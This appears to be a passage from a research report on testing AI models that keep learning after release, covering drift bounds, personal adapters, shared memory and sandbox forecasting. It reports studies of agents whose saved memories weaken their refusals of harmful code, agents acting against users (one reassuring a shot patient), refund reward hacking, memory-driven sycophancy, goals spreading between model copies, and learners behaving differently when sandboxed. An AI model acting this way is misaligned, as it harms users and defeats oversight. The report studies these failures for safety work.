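The developer can certify each term with the shrinking error budget from section 3, and the sum then holds for the whole series.

At 1% per update, the sum reaches 100% after 100 updates and then rules nothing out. With an update every five hours, that takes 21 days, or about four days at 5% per update. Certifying much less than 1% per update isn't practical because of the self-disagreement floor (section 5).

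The bound also overestimates drift. It counts a decision twice if one update changes it and another changes it back, and it adds a separate statistical margin for every update. For the four anchored updates, it gave 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama, about three times the measured drift.

A direct comparison avoids both problems. The developer keeps the original, runs it alongside the latest version on the same new requests, and computes one bound on the share of changed decisions. This gave 5.2% and 6.8%. The number of updates in between makes no difference to the result, so the method works as well after 1,000 updates as after four. (Repeated comparisons still need a shared error budget.)

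Neither method covers requests inside a declared region, and these regions also accumulate with each update. The four regions in this experiment covered 18.4%, 11.1%, 8.9% and 2.2% of the questions, so after four updates the guarantee no longer applied to about 41% of them. Those questions have to be tested against correct answers.

### A region of weights with a guaranteed score

A limit on weights can guarantee behaviour if the developer works out which weights are safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each weight an allowed range around its current value. Every model whose weights all stay within these ranges must keep a minimum accuracy on the old task.

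To check a box of allowed weights, researchers feed a test item through the network using ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Carrying these ranges through every layer gives a range for each output. An item counts as correct only if the right answer scores highest even in the worst case. An optimiser then enlarges the box while the worst-case accuracy stays above the minimum.

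After that, the developer can train the model on any data with any method. If a weight ends up outside its range, the developer moves it back to the nearest value inside the range.

Because the box is fixed, the guarantee holds for any number of updates that stay inside it, and small changes can't add up to a violation. Section 3 explains why this is hard to achieve with tests, though the guarantee covers only this one property. It is based on a sample of test items, so it needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy on the old task, the developer therefore needs a worst-case score of at least 93.9% on the sample, and the sample items must not have been used to choose the box.

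The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy on the new task, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured and found generally competitive with standard methods for preventing forgetting. But a large box may be of little use, because the optimiser tends to give the most room to weights that hardly matter. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20%, but it averaged 73% when the researchers used some examples of that task to decide which weights to leave free.

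The models were small. One had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Another was ResNet18, an image classifier, in which only the last layer changed after the first task. The experiments with language models froze the models' weights and trained only a single layer on top, for example to detect hate speech.

Computing the ranges takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally, and all the experiments ran on a machine with two Nvidia L40 graphics cards. The main obstacle to larger models is that the ranges widen with every layer until they are too wide to prove anything. The early layers of a deep network may have to stay almost frozen to keep the guarantee.

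### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also confines each weight to a range, but takes the ranges from the format of the model file. Developers quantize many released models, which means rounding the weights to save space. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. Liu and colleagues call that interval a cell and let the model learn only by moving its weights within their cells.

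Their formula for a weight in use is

$$w = \hat{w} + M \tanh(u),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the stored value, $M$ is the distance from it to the nearer edge of the cell (with a small safety margin), and $u$ is what training adjusts. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. Rounding the updated weights with the original scales therefore gives back the original file, bit for bit. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the release exactly.

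Liu and colleagues prove this property, provided the number format is precise enough to represent positions inside a cell. They also checked it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. At that size, the released file is 12.2 GB and the update adds 0.1–0.4 GB. In two long series of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell.

The proof does not cover how the updated model behaves, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the original validation carries over. In one of their tests, a model was useless even though every weight was within its limit. They took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 2.1 million, compared with 11 and 29 for an intact model on two sets of text.

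They also tried to calculate in advance how much an update could change the model's outputs. For random movements inside the cells, their estimate was too low by a factor of 16 to 383, so they treat it as a rough guide and measure the change instead.

Measured results were better for ordinary updates. The method wrote 83–99% of a set of real facts into published 4-bit models. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned six tasks in sequence, with regular practice on earlier material, retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But general ability declined over a full series, with scores falling by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three standard benchmarks and by 13.7 points on a fourth, HellaSwag.

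The cells also fill up as the model learns more tasks. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each task after the first left 78–85% of the remaining room. At 80%, about a tenth would be left after ten more tasks. Liu and colleagues restore the room by rounding the weights again, but this creates a new file, which replaces the original as the base of the model in use.

The method is useful for validation mainly because the tested release is always available if a developer needs to undo a bad update. Section 4 described how this otherwise requires stored snapshots. The memory saving is still theoretical, because the experiments expanded the weights to full size to run the updated model.

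### Why on-policy learning forgets less

Some training methods keep the model close to the original without an explicit limit. One is on-policy training, which uses answers the model itself has just produced. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged older skills much less.

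Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions. On-policy training starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely, so it tends to find a solution near the model's existing habits. Imitation pulls the model towards the supplied answers, however far they are from those habits. They prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In language models, they measured this tendency but did not prove it.

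The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. A method that trained only on the model's own right answers behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like imitation. In the digit experiment, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing outputs. So forgetting seems to depend more on how far training moves the model's outputs than on the algorithm.

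The experiments by Usama and Qadir partly support this. Reinforcement learning caused less leakage than supervised training in all eight matched comparisons, but it still changed 5.0–27.3% of decisions outside the declared region. They also found that penalising the KL divergence on the training prompts did not reliably control leakage, so a measure can predict forgetting across many training runs and still be a poor choice for limiting updates.

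*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-policy alternative for developers who have good examples but no reward. The same model acts as a teacher, which sees the question and an expert's example answer, and as a student, which sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with extra information, it stays fairly close to the original. In a tool-use test, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

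A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way learned three tasks in a row without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost each task as it learned the next. The method takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times as long, and it still causes some forgetting of general skills. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

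Cursor's loop (section 2) is close to on-policy, which should reduce forgetting but doesn't prevent reward hacking. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing began with responses the model was already giving.

### What a tight limit costs

Tighter limits reduce how much the model can learn. In one test, Usama and Qadir penalised changes on the training prompts strongly enough for the news-filing update to pass. The intended change fell from 83 points to 2.4 in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. Anchoring restricts learning much less, but it still reduced the medical adapter's gain in Qwen from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. In-cell learning preserved performance on old tasks well, but scores on new tasks, measured just after training on each one, fell from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last. The self-distillation method works poorly when the desired behaviour is very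 different from the model's current behaviour, such as when a model that answers directly has to learn to write out its reasoning.

Limits also preserve the current model's behavior, good or bad. Anchoring removed the medical adapter's small gain in accuracy outside medicine along with the harmful changes. If OpenAI had anchored its next update to the sycophantic GPT-4o, the penalty would have discouraged removing the flattery unless OpenAI had declared flattery a behavior to change.

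Declaring in advance the region where a model may change suits planned updates better than everyday learning. A company adding medical knowledge knows roughly where the model should change, but a developer training on the last five hours of user activity doesn't. A coding company could declare all coding requests as the region and protect everything else, but then the certificate wouldn't cover most of its traffic.

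A workable compromise is for the developer to limit total drift from the last fully tested version and rerun the full tests when the model reaches that limit. In the experiment with four anchored updates, the certified drift for Qwen was 5.2%, so a 5% limit would have required a retest before the fourth update was released. With an update every five hours, the developer would have to retest within a day. Everyday updates may change the model less than the experiment's four new subjects did, which would allow more time between retests. After each retest, the developer can measure drift from the newly tested version, but should also keep comparing the model with the original to prevent the slow decline described in section 3 from starting again.

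## Validating a different model for every user

A limit on drift is easy to manage when everyone shares one model, because the developer only has to measure how far that model has drifted. If a product learns separately for each of 100 million users, the developer has to measure drift in 100 million versions, and a user may have a version that no one else has. Some parts of the product are still the same for everyone, so the developer can test those once. How much is left to test depends on how the product creates the personal versions.

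### How personal versions arise

The most direct way to make a per-user variant is to train an adapter on the user's own data. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) study this on phones in *Heirloom*. The vendor supplies a base model and a general adapter for some task, such as tagging films, and the phone trains the adapter further on the tags its owner has chosen. For a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, the personal adapter has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes. It lasts until the phone trains it again or the vendor replaces the base model. Phone platforms already load adapters trained by vendors and app developers, but training personal adapters on the phone is still at the research stage.

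Training a model takes much more memory than running it. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid training on the phone. A second network, trained in advance, generates adapters for all users. On the phone, this generator uses examples from the user to produce a personal adapter without further training. The phone runs the generator once or occasionally, and can then delete it. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a generator that uses a profile of the user and works even for people who were not in its training data.

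The personal part can also be tiny. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a shared bank of adapter pieces. The system selects pieces based on a user's history, adjusts the mixture for each request, and trains only eight numbers for that user. The private adapters used for comparison have 4.19 million parameters each. Sharing works because people's adapters overlap. In one test, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for 32 random directions.

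*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes models with 3 billion parameters that use test-time training to compress a long document into their weights. This produces a lasting personal variant only if the operator keeps the updated weights after each session.

| Kind of variant | How long it lasts | What the developer can test once | What differs between users |
|---|---|---|---|
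| Trained adapter | Until the next training run or base upgrade | Base model and starting adapter | Millions of adapter weights |
| Generated adapter | Until the generator runs again | Base model and generator | The generated weights |
| Short user code | Until the system fits it again | Base model, shared pieces and selection rules | Eight numbers and the choice of pieces |
| Memory store | Until someone edits or deletes the entries | Base model and the rules for saving and retrieving | The stored text |
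| Test-time training | Until the weights reset | Starting weights and learning rule | The weights after reading |

Testing the shared parts is worthwhile because a fault there can affect every user. But the results may not hold once a user's personal part is added. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the base model never refuses anything, so the adapter alone determines whether the combined model is safe.

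### Whether personal learning weakens safety

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training (section 1). Researchers have since looked for ways to fix this. *CSULoRA* (2026) focuses on correcting an adapter after training, and describes other methods that either prune the layers most likely to harm safety or penalise drift during training.

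Narrow training can also have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A test limited to the subject of the training can therefore miss the damage. The finding is weaker evidence about ordinary personalisation, because the researchers chose the insecure examples deliberately.

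*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that memory alone can make an agent that learns from its own work refuse far fewer harmful requests. The researchers let a coding agent work on a set of software problems for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references instead of rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

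In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models memories of past actions and the feedback each action had received. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. In one case, a person told a medical agent they had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment shows that such memories are dangerous but doesn't measure how often they form.

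The speed of the decline affects when to test. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began treating refunds as a way to earn ratings. Models that trained on their own generated data declined gradually over 200 training steps. Regular tests suit a gradual decline, but a memory store may also need a test after an unusual entry.

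*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured two faults in assistants that remember facts about their users. In cross-domain leakage, an irrelevant memory distorts an answer, for example when a fact about someone's schooling affects an answer about their health. In memory-induced sycophancy, the assistant defers to a belief or trait in its memory when the question calls for an objective answer. The benchmark contains 200 cases of each fault, plus 100 in which the assistant should use its memory. Each case includes 4 to 16 memories.

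| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran controls to check that memory was responsible. Swapping memories between cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

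These rates are much higher than a typical user would experience. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. A model with a 53% leakage rate gave a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison between models is more informative, because it shows that the same memories can cause many more failures with one base model than with another.

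### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a company tests 3,000 randomly chosen variants out of 100 million, and all of them pass. By the calculation in section 5, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the variants are bad. But that could still mean up to 100,000 people have a bad variant. Reducing that number requires many more tests. The costs below use section 2's estimate of $660 per run of the suite.

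| People who could still have a bad variant | Variants to test, all passing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | $2 million |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | $198 million |
| 100 | 3 million | $2 billion |

If the suite catches only 80% of bad variants, the figure in the first row becomes 125,000 people. Repeating the smallest test every week to keep up with the models' learning would cost about $103 million a year.

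Testing more users' variants, with fewer tests on each, can help. Suppose a bad variant misbehaves on one request in ten, and the company can grade 300,000 answers. If it grades 100 answers from each of 3,000 variants, it will almost certainly detect any bad variant it samples, but if it finds none, up to 100,000 people could still be affected. If it grades one answer from each of 300,000 variants, it will miss most of the bad ones it samples, but finding none lowers that upper bound to 10,000 people. This works for faults that a single answer can reveal, such as working malware, but detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many answers from the same variant.

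A bound on the population also gives no assurance to any particular user. To certify one person's variant, the company would have to test it on that person's own requests. Even if the variant changes no decisions outside its declared region, Usama and Qadir's method needs about 451 requests to show that it changes fewer than 2% of them, which takes 45 days for someone who sends ten requests a day. One changed decision raises the requirement to 587 requests, or 59 days. The self-disagreement described in section 5 makes at least one change very likely. An adapter that retrains every night would change long before the test was complete.

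### Choosing which variants to test

Stratified sampling, which divides users into groups and samples each separately, is useful if faults depend on what people use the product for. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. If medical users make up 0.5% of the 100 million, a random sample of 3,000 includes only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 of their variants pass, up to 18% of the group, or about 90,000 people, could have a faulty one. If the sample instead includes 3,000 medical users and all their variants pass, that upper limit falls to about 500 people.

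The company can also start by testing the variants that have drifted most. To measure drift, each phone runs the base model and the personal version on the same prompts and reports how much their answers differ. If 0.05% of variants are bad and half of those are among the 1% with the most drift, testing 3,000 variants from that 1% would find about 75 bad ones, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size.

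The correlation between KL divergence and leakage in section 7 supports this approach for faults that change many decisions. The approach is less reliable for rare harms. For example, a service agent that has learned to give away refunds might differ very little from the original on ordinary prompts. The company should therefore also test a random sample of variants, partly because passes among the most-drifted variants don't bound the failure rate among the rest.

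### Synthetic users and worst-case search

A company can test models adapted to synthetic users before release, without using anyone's private data. It writes a history for each synthetic user, runs the same learning process on it that it would use for a real user, and tests the resulting model. This takes especially little compute with an adapter generator, which produces each new adapter in one pass through the network instead of a training run. The company can include users who would rarely appear in a random sample, such as someone who has discussed medication with the assistant for a year.

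PersistBench shows how to search for difficult cases. A language model writes a small set of memories and a question, and another model judges how badly three target models respond. The search then creates variations on the cases that caused the worst failures. Three other models check that the failures aren't specific to the original targets. Finally, a model adds unrelated memories, and people check that each case is realistic.

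The results can help the company choose settings that apply to everyone. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that gives the model only memories similar to the question. Raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the model then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When a language model selected the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and sycophancy barely changed.

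Synthetic histories may miss faults that develop over months of real use, for the reason given in section 1. A clean result from synthetic users also gives no statistical bound on the fault rate among real users, because the company didn't sample the synthetic users from the real population.

Worst-case search looks for the most harmful variant the system allows, however unlikely. An exhaustive search is infeasible for a private adapter with 4.19 million parameters, but conceivable for the eight-number code that Sui and colleagues use. Ten settings for each number give 100 million combinations, which is too many to run a full test suite on each but few enough for an automated search to explore. Sui and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the code can move from its starting point during training.

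The search would still have to cover the choice of shared pieces, which depends on the user's history and on each request. Eight numbers can also greatly affect behaviour. Sui and colleagues' 12 measures cover how well the system personalises its answers, but not whether it stays safe. Unless the company can prove a bound for every setting, as section 7 described for small networks, finding no bad variant is only moderately good evidence that none exists.

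A worst-case test can also be too strict, rejecting a useful system because of an adapter that no ordinary history would produce. How much that matters depends partly on whether users might deliberately steer the learning (section 9).

### Pooled monitoring and limits on every variant

Monitoring many users together works well for faults that their variants share. If 100 million people send ten requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a million occurs 1,000 times a day, often enough for a reliable classifier to detect it quickly. But a fault in only one person's variant produces at most ten bad answers a day among a billion, so pooled monitoring could easily miss it.

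Monitoring each user separately creates the opposite problem. The detector in section 6 averaged at least 1,000 days between false alarms. If the average were exactly 1,000 days, 100 million copies of the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. The company can reduce the number of false alarms by pooling users whose variants share something, such as a starting adapter or generator version, and then investigating individuals only in groups where the rate has risen.

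The company can limit what every variant does without finding out which ones are bad. The permission checks in section 6 run outside the model, so they apply to every user's variant. A phone can also run its own release gate. After each night's training, it tests the new adapter on the 200 refusal probes from section 6 and keeps the previous adapter if the new one fails. Because these tests run on users' devices, the company doesn't have to pay for 100 million test runs.

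Such a gate still lets some bad variants through. Suppose that one night 0.1% of the adapters become bad enough to comply with 2% of the probes. The gate catches about 98% of those 100,000 adapters, which leaves roughly 1,800 people with a bad one. A second check on how far the adapter has drifted from the last tested version would catch some of the rest.

### When the base model changes

An adapter that passed its tests on one base model may fail on the next, even if the new base has passed its own tests. Neither set of tests covers the two together, so in principle the company has to test every base with every adapter. Three bases and 100 million adapters make 300 million combinations. Most users run only one base at a time, but when the company replaces that base, all the adapter tests run on it become out of date.

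Chen and colleagues used 19 people's film tags to train a personal adapter for each person on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then moved the adapters unchanged to a newer version with the same structure. The adapters loaded normally, but average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and 18 of the 19 people got worse results. With the newer model, the adapters gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Larger upgrades change the layers and vocabulary, so the old adapter can't load at all. In two such upgrades, switching to the vendor's general adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 and 12.1 points. These experiments tested accuracy, and a base update's effect on a personal adapter's refusals could be larger or smaller.

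Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with task-specific adapters in *ReLoRA*. They trained a Llama model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, and attached the original adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original base, but better than no adapter. Its performance didn't decline steadily, and of the four updated versions, it did best on the last. The number of base updates since the last test is therefore a poor guide to which adapters need testing.

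Retraining every adapter would take a central provider a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters, at four hours each on a high-end graphics processor, would take 8,000 processor-hours each time the base model is updated. At the same rate, 100 million adapters would take 400 million processor-hours. Xu and colleagues' method starts from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model. It restores an adapter to the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested, but the provider still has to test each restored adapter.

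Chen and colleagues use the old personal model to train its replacement. The phone runs the old model on stored film descriptions, saves its answers and trains a new adapter to reproduce them. This kept film-tagging accuracy at about its earlier level in three upgrades to a new generation of model. One upgrade took 38 minutes and used a fifth of a phone's battery. The phone can also hold back some descriptions from training and check whether the old and new models agree on them. This serves as a personal regression test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A new model that agrees with the old one also reproduces its faults, so the phone should run the refusal probes separately.

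App developers face a smaller version of the same problem. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells them to train an adapter for each toolkit version, evaluate every adapter on each model version, and test the adapters for safety. An app with five adapters that supports three model versions therefore needs 15 sets of tests. According to a reply in Apple's developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

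### Memory shared between users

The sampling bounds assume that a bad variant affects only one user. But if several users' assistants read and write the same memory store, one user's conversation can change everyone's answers. Suppose a company's AI support agents share their notes, and one saves the false lesson that customers are happiest when they get refunds. The other agents may start granting refunds too, although their weights and instructions haven't changed.

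*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the passing of goals and values between copies of a model "memetic spread". Its example is several coding agents that share one instruction file, and it predicts that future agents will share larger memory stores or even weight updates. It also discusses Alex Mallen's argument that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a model a reason to pass them on. These arguments are about what could happen, and the essay doesn't measure how fast goals or values spread.

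If a fault spreads quickly, a bound that was correct last week can be badly out of date. Suppose a fault starts in one variant and the number of affected users doubles every day. If the company has 100 million users and tests a new random sample of 3,000 variants each day, it is more likely than not to have sampled an affected variant by day 14, when about 16,000 people are affected.

Testing a shared store therefore makes more sense than sampling its users. The company can keep each new entry private to the user whose conversation produced it until the entry passes a check. The check should run the model on the same probes with and without the entry, because an entry that looks harmless can still weaken refusals. The company should also test combinations of entries periodically. Labels like those in section 4 would let it remove a bad entry along with any later entries based on it.

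### Testing variants without reading private data

To inspect a personal variant, the company may have to look at private information. A memory store can contain health problems, family disputes and passwords in plain text. An adapter is harder to read, but Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to test whether a particular record was in its training data. They also point out that keeping a user's labelled history for future retraining conflicts with the principle of storing as little personal data as possible.

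Asking for consent solves only part of the problem. If 60% of users agree to let the company test their variants, a sample of 3,000 gives a bound only for those 60 million people. The other 40 million may use the product differently, particularly if they refused because they discuss sensitive subjects with it.

The company can instead send the tests to the phones and collect only the results. This protects users' data much better, although a failed test can still reveal something about the phone's owner. A standard solution is to add noise by having each phone report its true result 75% of the time and the opposite result 25% of the time, so that no single report proves a variant failed. The company can correct for these known percentages in the total. But with the noise, it would need about 2 million reports instead of 3,000 to show that at most 0.1% of variants are bad. That may be feasible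 when the phones run the tests.

Tests can also run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a server whose contents the operator can't normally read. Augenstein and colleagues suggest training their adapter generator in such an environment on data from many users. A similar environment could be used to test a copy of a user's variant and release only the score. The user still has to trust the hardware and the software that runs in it.

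Finding the cause of a failure is harder than counting failures. If a phone reports that its adapter has started complying with dangerous requests, the evidence of what caused the change may be in conversations that the company can't read or that the phone has already deleted. *You Snooze, You Lose* notes that privacy policies and storage limits often prevent a developer from going back to an adapter's training data and adding safety examples. The company can restore an earlier adapter, but if it doesn't find the cause, the same data may lead to the same failure again. To look for the cause, it can ask the user to share the relevant conversations or try to reproduce the failure with synthetic histories.

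## Testing the learning process instead of the model

A company can't test 100 million personal variants one by one, but the same update procedure produced all of them. An update procedure is the fixed recipe that turns each version of a model into the next: the data, the learning rule, the limits on change and the checks. A developer can test this recipe instead, by finding out what range of models it can produce and how often they turn out bad. The results would also cover versions that don't exist yet, as long as neither the recipe nor the users' behaviour changed much. (Medical regulators already approve some plans for changes in advance, as section 10 describes.)

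### Score each answer before learning from it

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes a simple method for testing a model while it learns, called progressive validation. The current version of the model answers each request, and a grader scores the answer before the model may learn from that request. The average of the scores estimates the average error rate of the versions that answered.

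Every score is fair because the version of the model that answered had never seen the request. Blum and colleagues prove that the usual statistical bounds hold as if the developer had set all these requests aside for testing, even though the model also learns from them. In their experiment, each example had 1,000 yes-or-no features, one of which always matched the correct answer. Each example rules out about half of the remaining features, so about ten examples can take a learner from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. The learner therefore did much better with progressive validation than when it lost ten examples to testing.

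Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001, with a journal version in 2004), prove a similar bound for any learning algorithm. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the version that answers request $t$, $\ell_t$ the loss on that answer (between 0 and 1), and the risk of a version its expected loss on a new request. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

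$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{risk}(h_{t-1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

Suppose people grade 500 of the support assistant's answers a day, as in section 6, while the assistant keeps learning. After 20 days they have graded 10,000 answers. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.025, so if 5% of the graded answers were wrong, the average error rate of the versions in use was at most about 7.5%. The bound in Blum and colleagues' paper adds half as much, which gives 6.2%.

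*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) points out that the same argument gives a lower bound, which a developer could use to show that a procedure has failed. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms* (2005) gives a tighter upper bound for rare faults. If a reliable classifier checked a million answers and found faults in 0.1% of them, the upper bound would fall from 0.34% to 0.16%.

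### Why the bound doesn't cover today's model

All these bounds apply to an average over the whole run. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of requests wrong each day for 19 days, then learns something harmful and gets half of them wrong on the 20th. The average error rate is 4.4%, and the bound is still below 7%. The guarantee is correct but useless to someone who contacts the assistant on the 20th day. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) makes the same point about the mathematics, noting that the theorem bounds the average of many solutions when the aim is usually to produce one.

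The developer can compute the bound from the last day alone, but with 500 answers the margin grows to 11 points, or 5.5 with the tighter bound. Another option is to choose one version of the model from the run and stop training it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues test each version on the examples that came after it, add a penalty for small samples to its error, and pick the version with the lowest total. The newest versions have few later examples, so their penalties are large and the method may well pick an old version. The guarantee also covers that version only if it stops learning.

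The proofs assume that requests are independent draws from one distribution, but in practice a model's answers affect what people ask next. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish cases where users react to the model from cases where the model chooses its own next input, for example by deciding which tool to call.

Suppose 10% of requests are medical, and the assistant gets 40% of those wrong and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 5.8%. If the medical users give up and leave, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model has not improved. The scores then measure how each version did on the requests it received, not how it would do on the original mix. The developer also can't tell from these scores what the same procedure would have produced with different users, and has to run it more than once to find out.

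### Running copies through simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process before release, using "trajectory elicitation sandboxes". The developer makes many copies of the system and gives each a long simulated history, with learning switched on. At intervals, the developer pauses learning, measures what the copy can do and how it tends to behave, and then lets it continue. The measurements show how each copy changes over time and, taken together, the kinds of behaviour that the learning procedure can lead to.

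Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which allows controlled comparisons and deliberate attacks. Simulated users can also supply inputs by reacting to the copy's answers, so a copy that flatters people gets the responses flattery would produce. If the real system will be able to choose its own tasks, the copy can do so too. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. If the product combines memory with weight updates, the sandbox has to run both.

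By the calculation in section 5, if 300 randomly generated histories all end well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. At ten conversations a day for six months, the 300 histories would require 540,000 simulated conversations. Testing each copy of the model 20 times at $660 a run would cost about $4 million, not including the conversations and the training. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 histories and about $40 million.

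Unlike the weekly sampling in section 8, this testing doesn't have to be repeated with every update. But, as with section 8's synthetic users, the 1% limit applies only to simulated histories, and the developer may not know how much real users differ from simulated ones until after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may also behave differently if it detects that it is in the sandbox.

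### Forecasting where a deployed system is heading

The sandbox also produces data for a predictive monitor, which estimates how the system will change, unlike the monitors in section 6, which detect faults that have already appeared. Each pause in the sandbox gives a training example consisting of the system's state at that moment, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour measured at a later pause. A developer can use these examples to train a model that forecasts, for example, the chance that an assistant's refusal rate will fall below 99% within a month.

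The forecast has to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the systems it gives a 10% chance of going wrong do go wrong. The monitor should also report when a system is becoming harder to predict, or when the system's inputs look like an attempt to steer it. The developer could then pause learning before any harm occurred.

Such a monitor is hard to train when failures are rare. If 1% of simulated histories end in failure, 300 histories contain about three failures, which is too few to learn from. The developer would have to add histories designed to cause failures, then correct the monitor's forecasts because failures would be more common in the training data than in reality.

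Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for a position and report no experiments of their own. The one working example they cite is a statistical model by Eric Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates within a single conversation. Forecasting months of learning is much harder. The customer-service agent in section 8 collapsed suddenly after round 60, and a monitor that extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no collapse.

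### Chaos and hidden valleys

Some systems may be impossible to forecast even with a good monitor. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw two possible obstacles to forecasting from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system initially differ by $d_0$, then after time $t$ they differ by roughly $d_0 e^{\lambda t}$, for some positive $\lambda$. If the difference doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. This is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, even though meteorologists know the equations. Two assistants that differ by one remembered conversation might likewise come to behave very differently.

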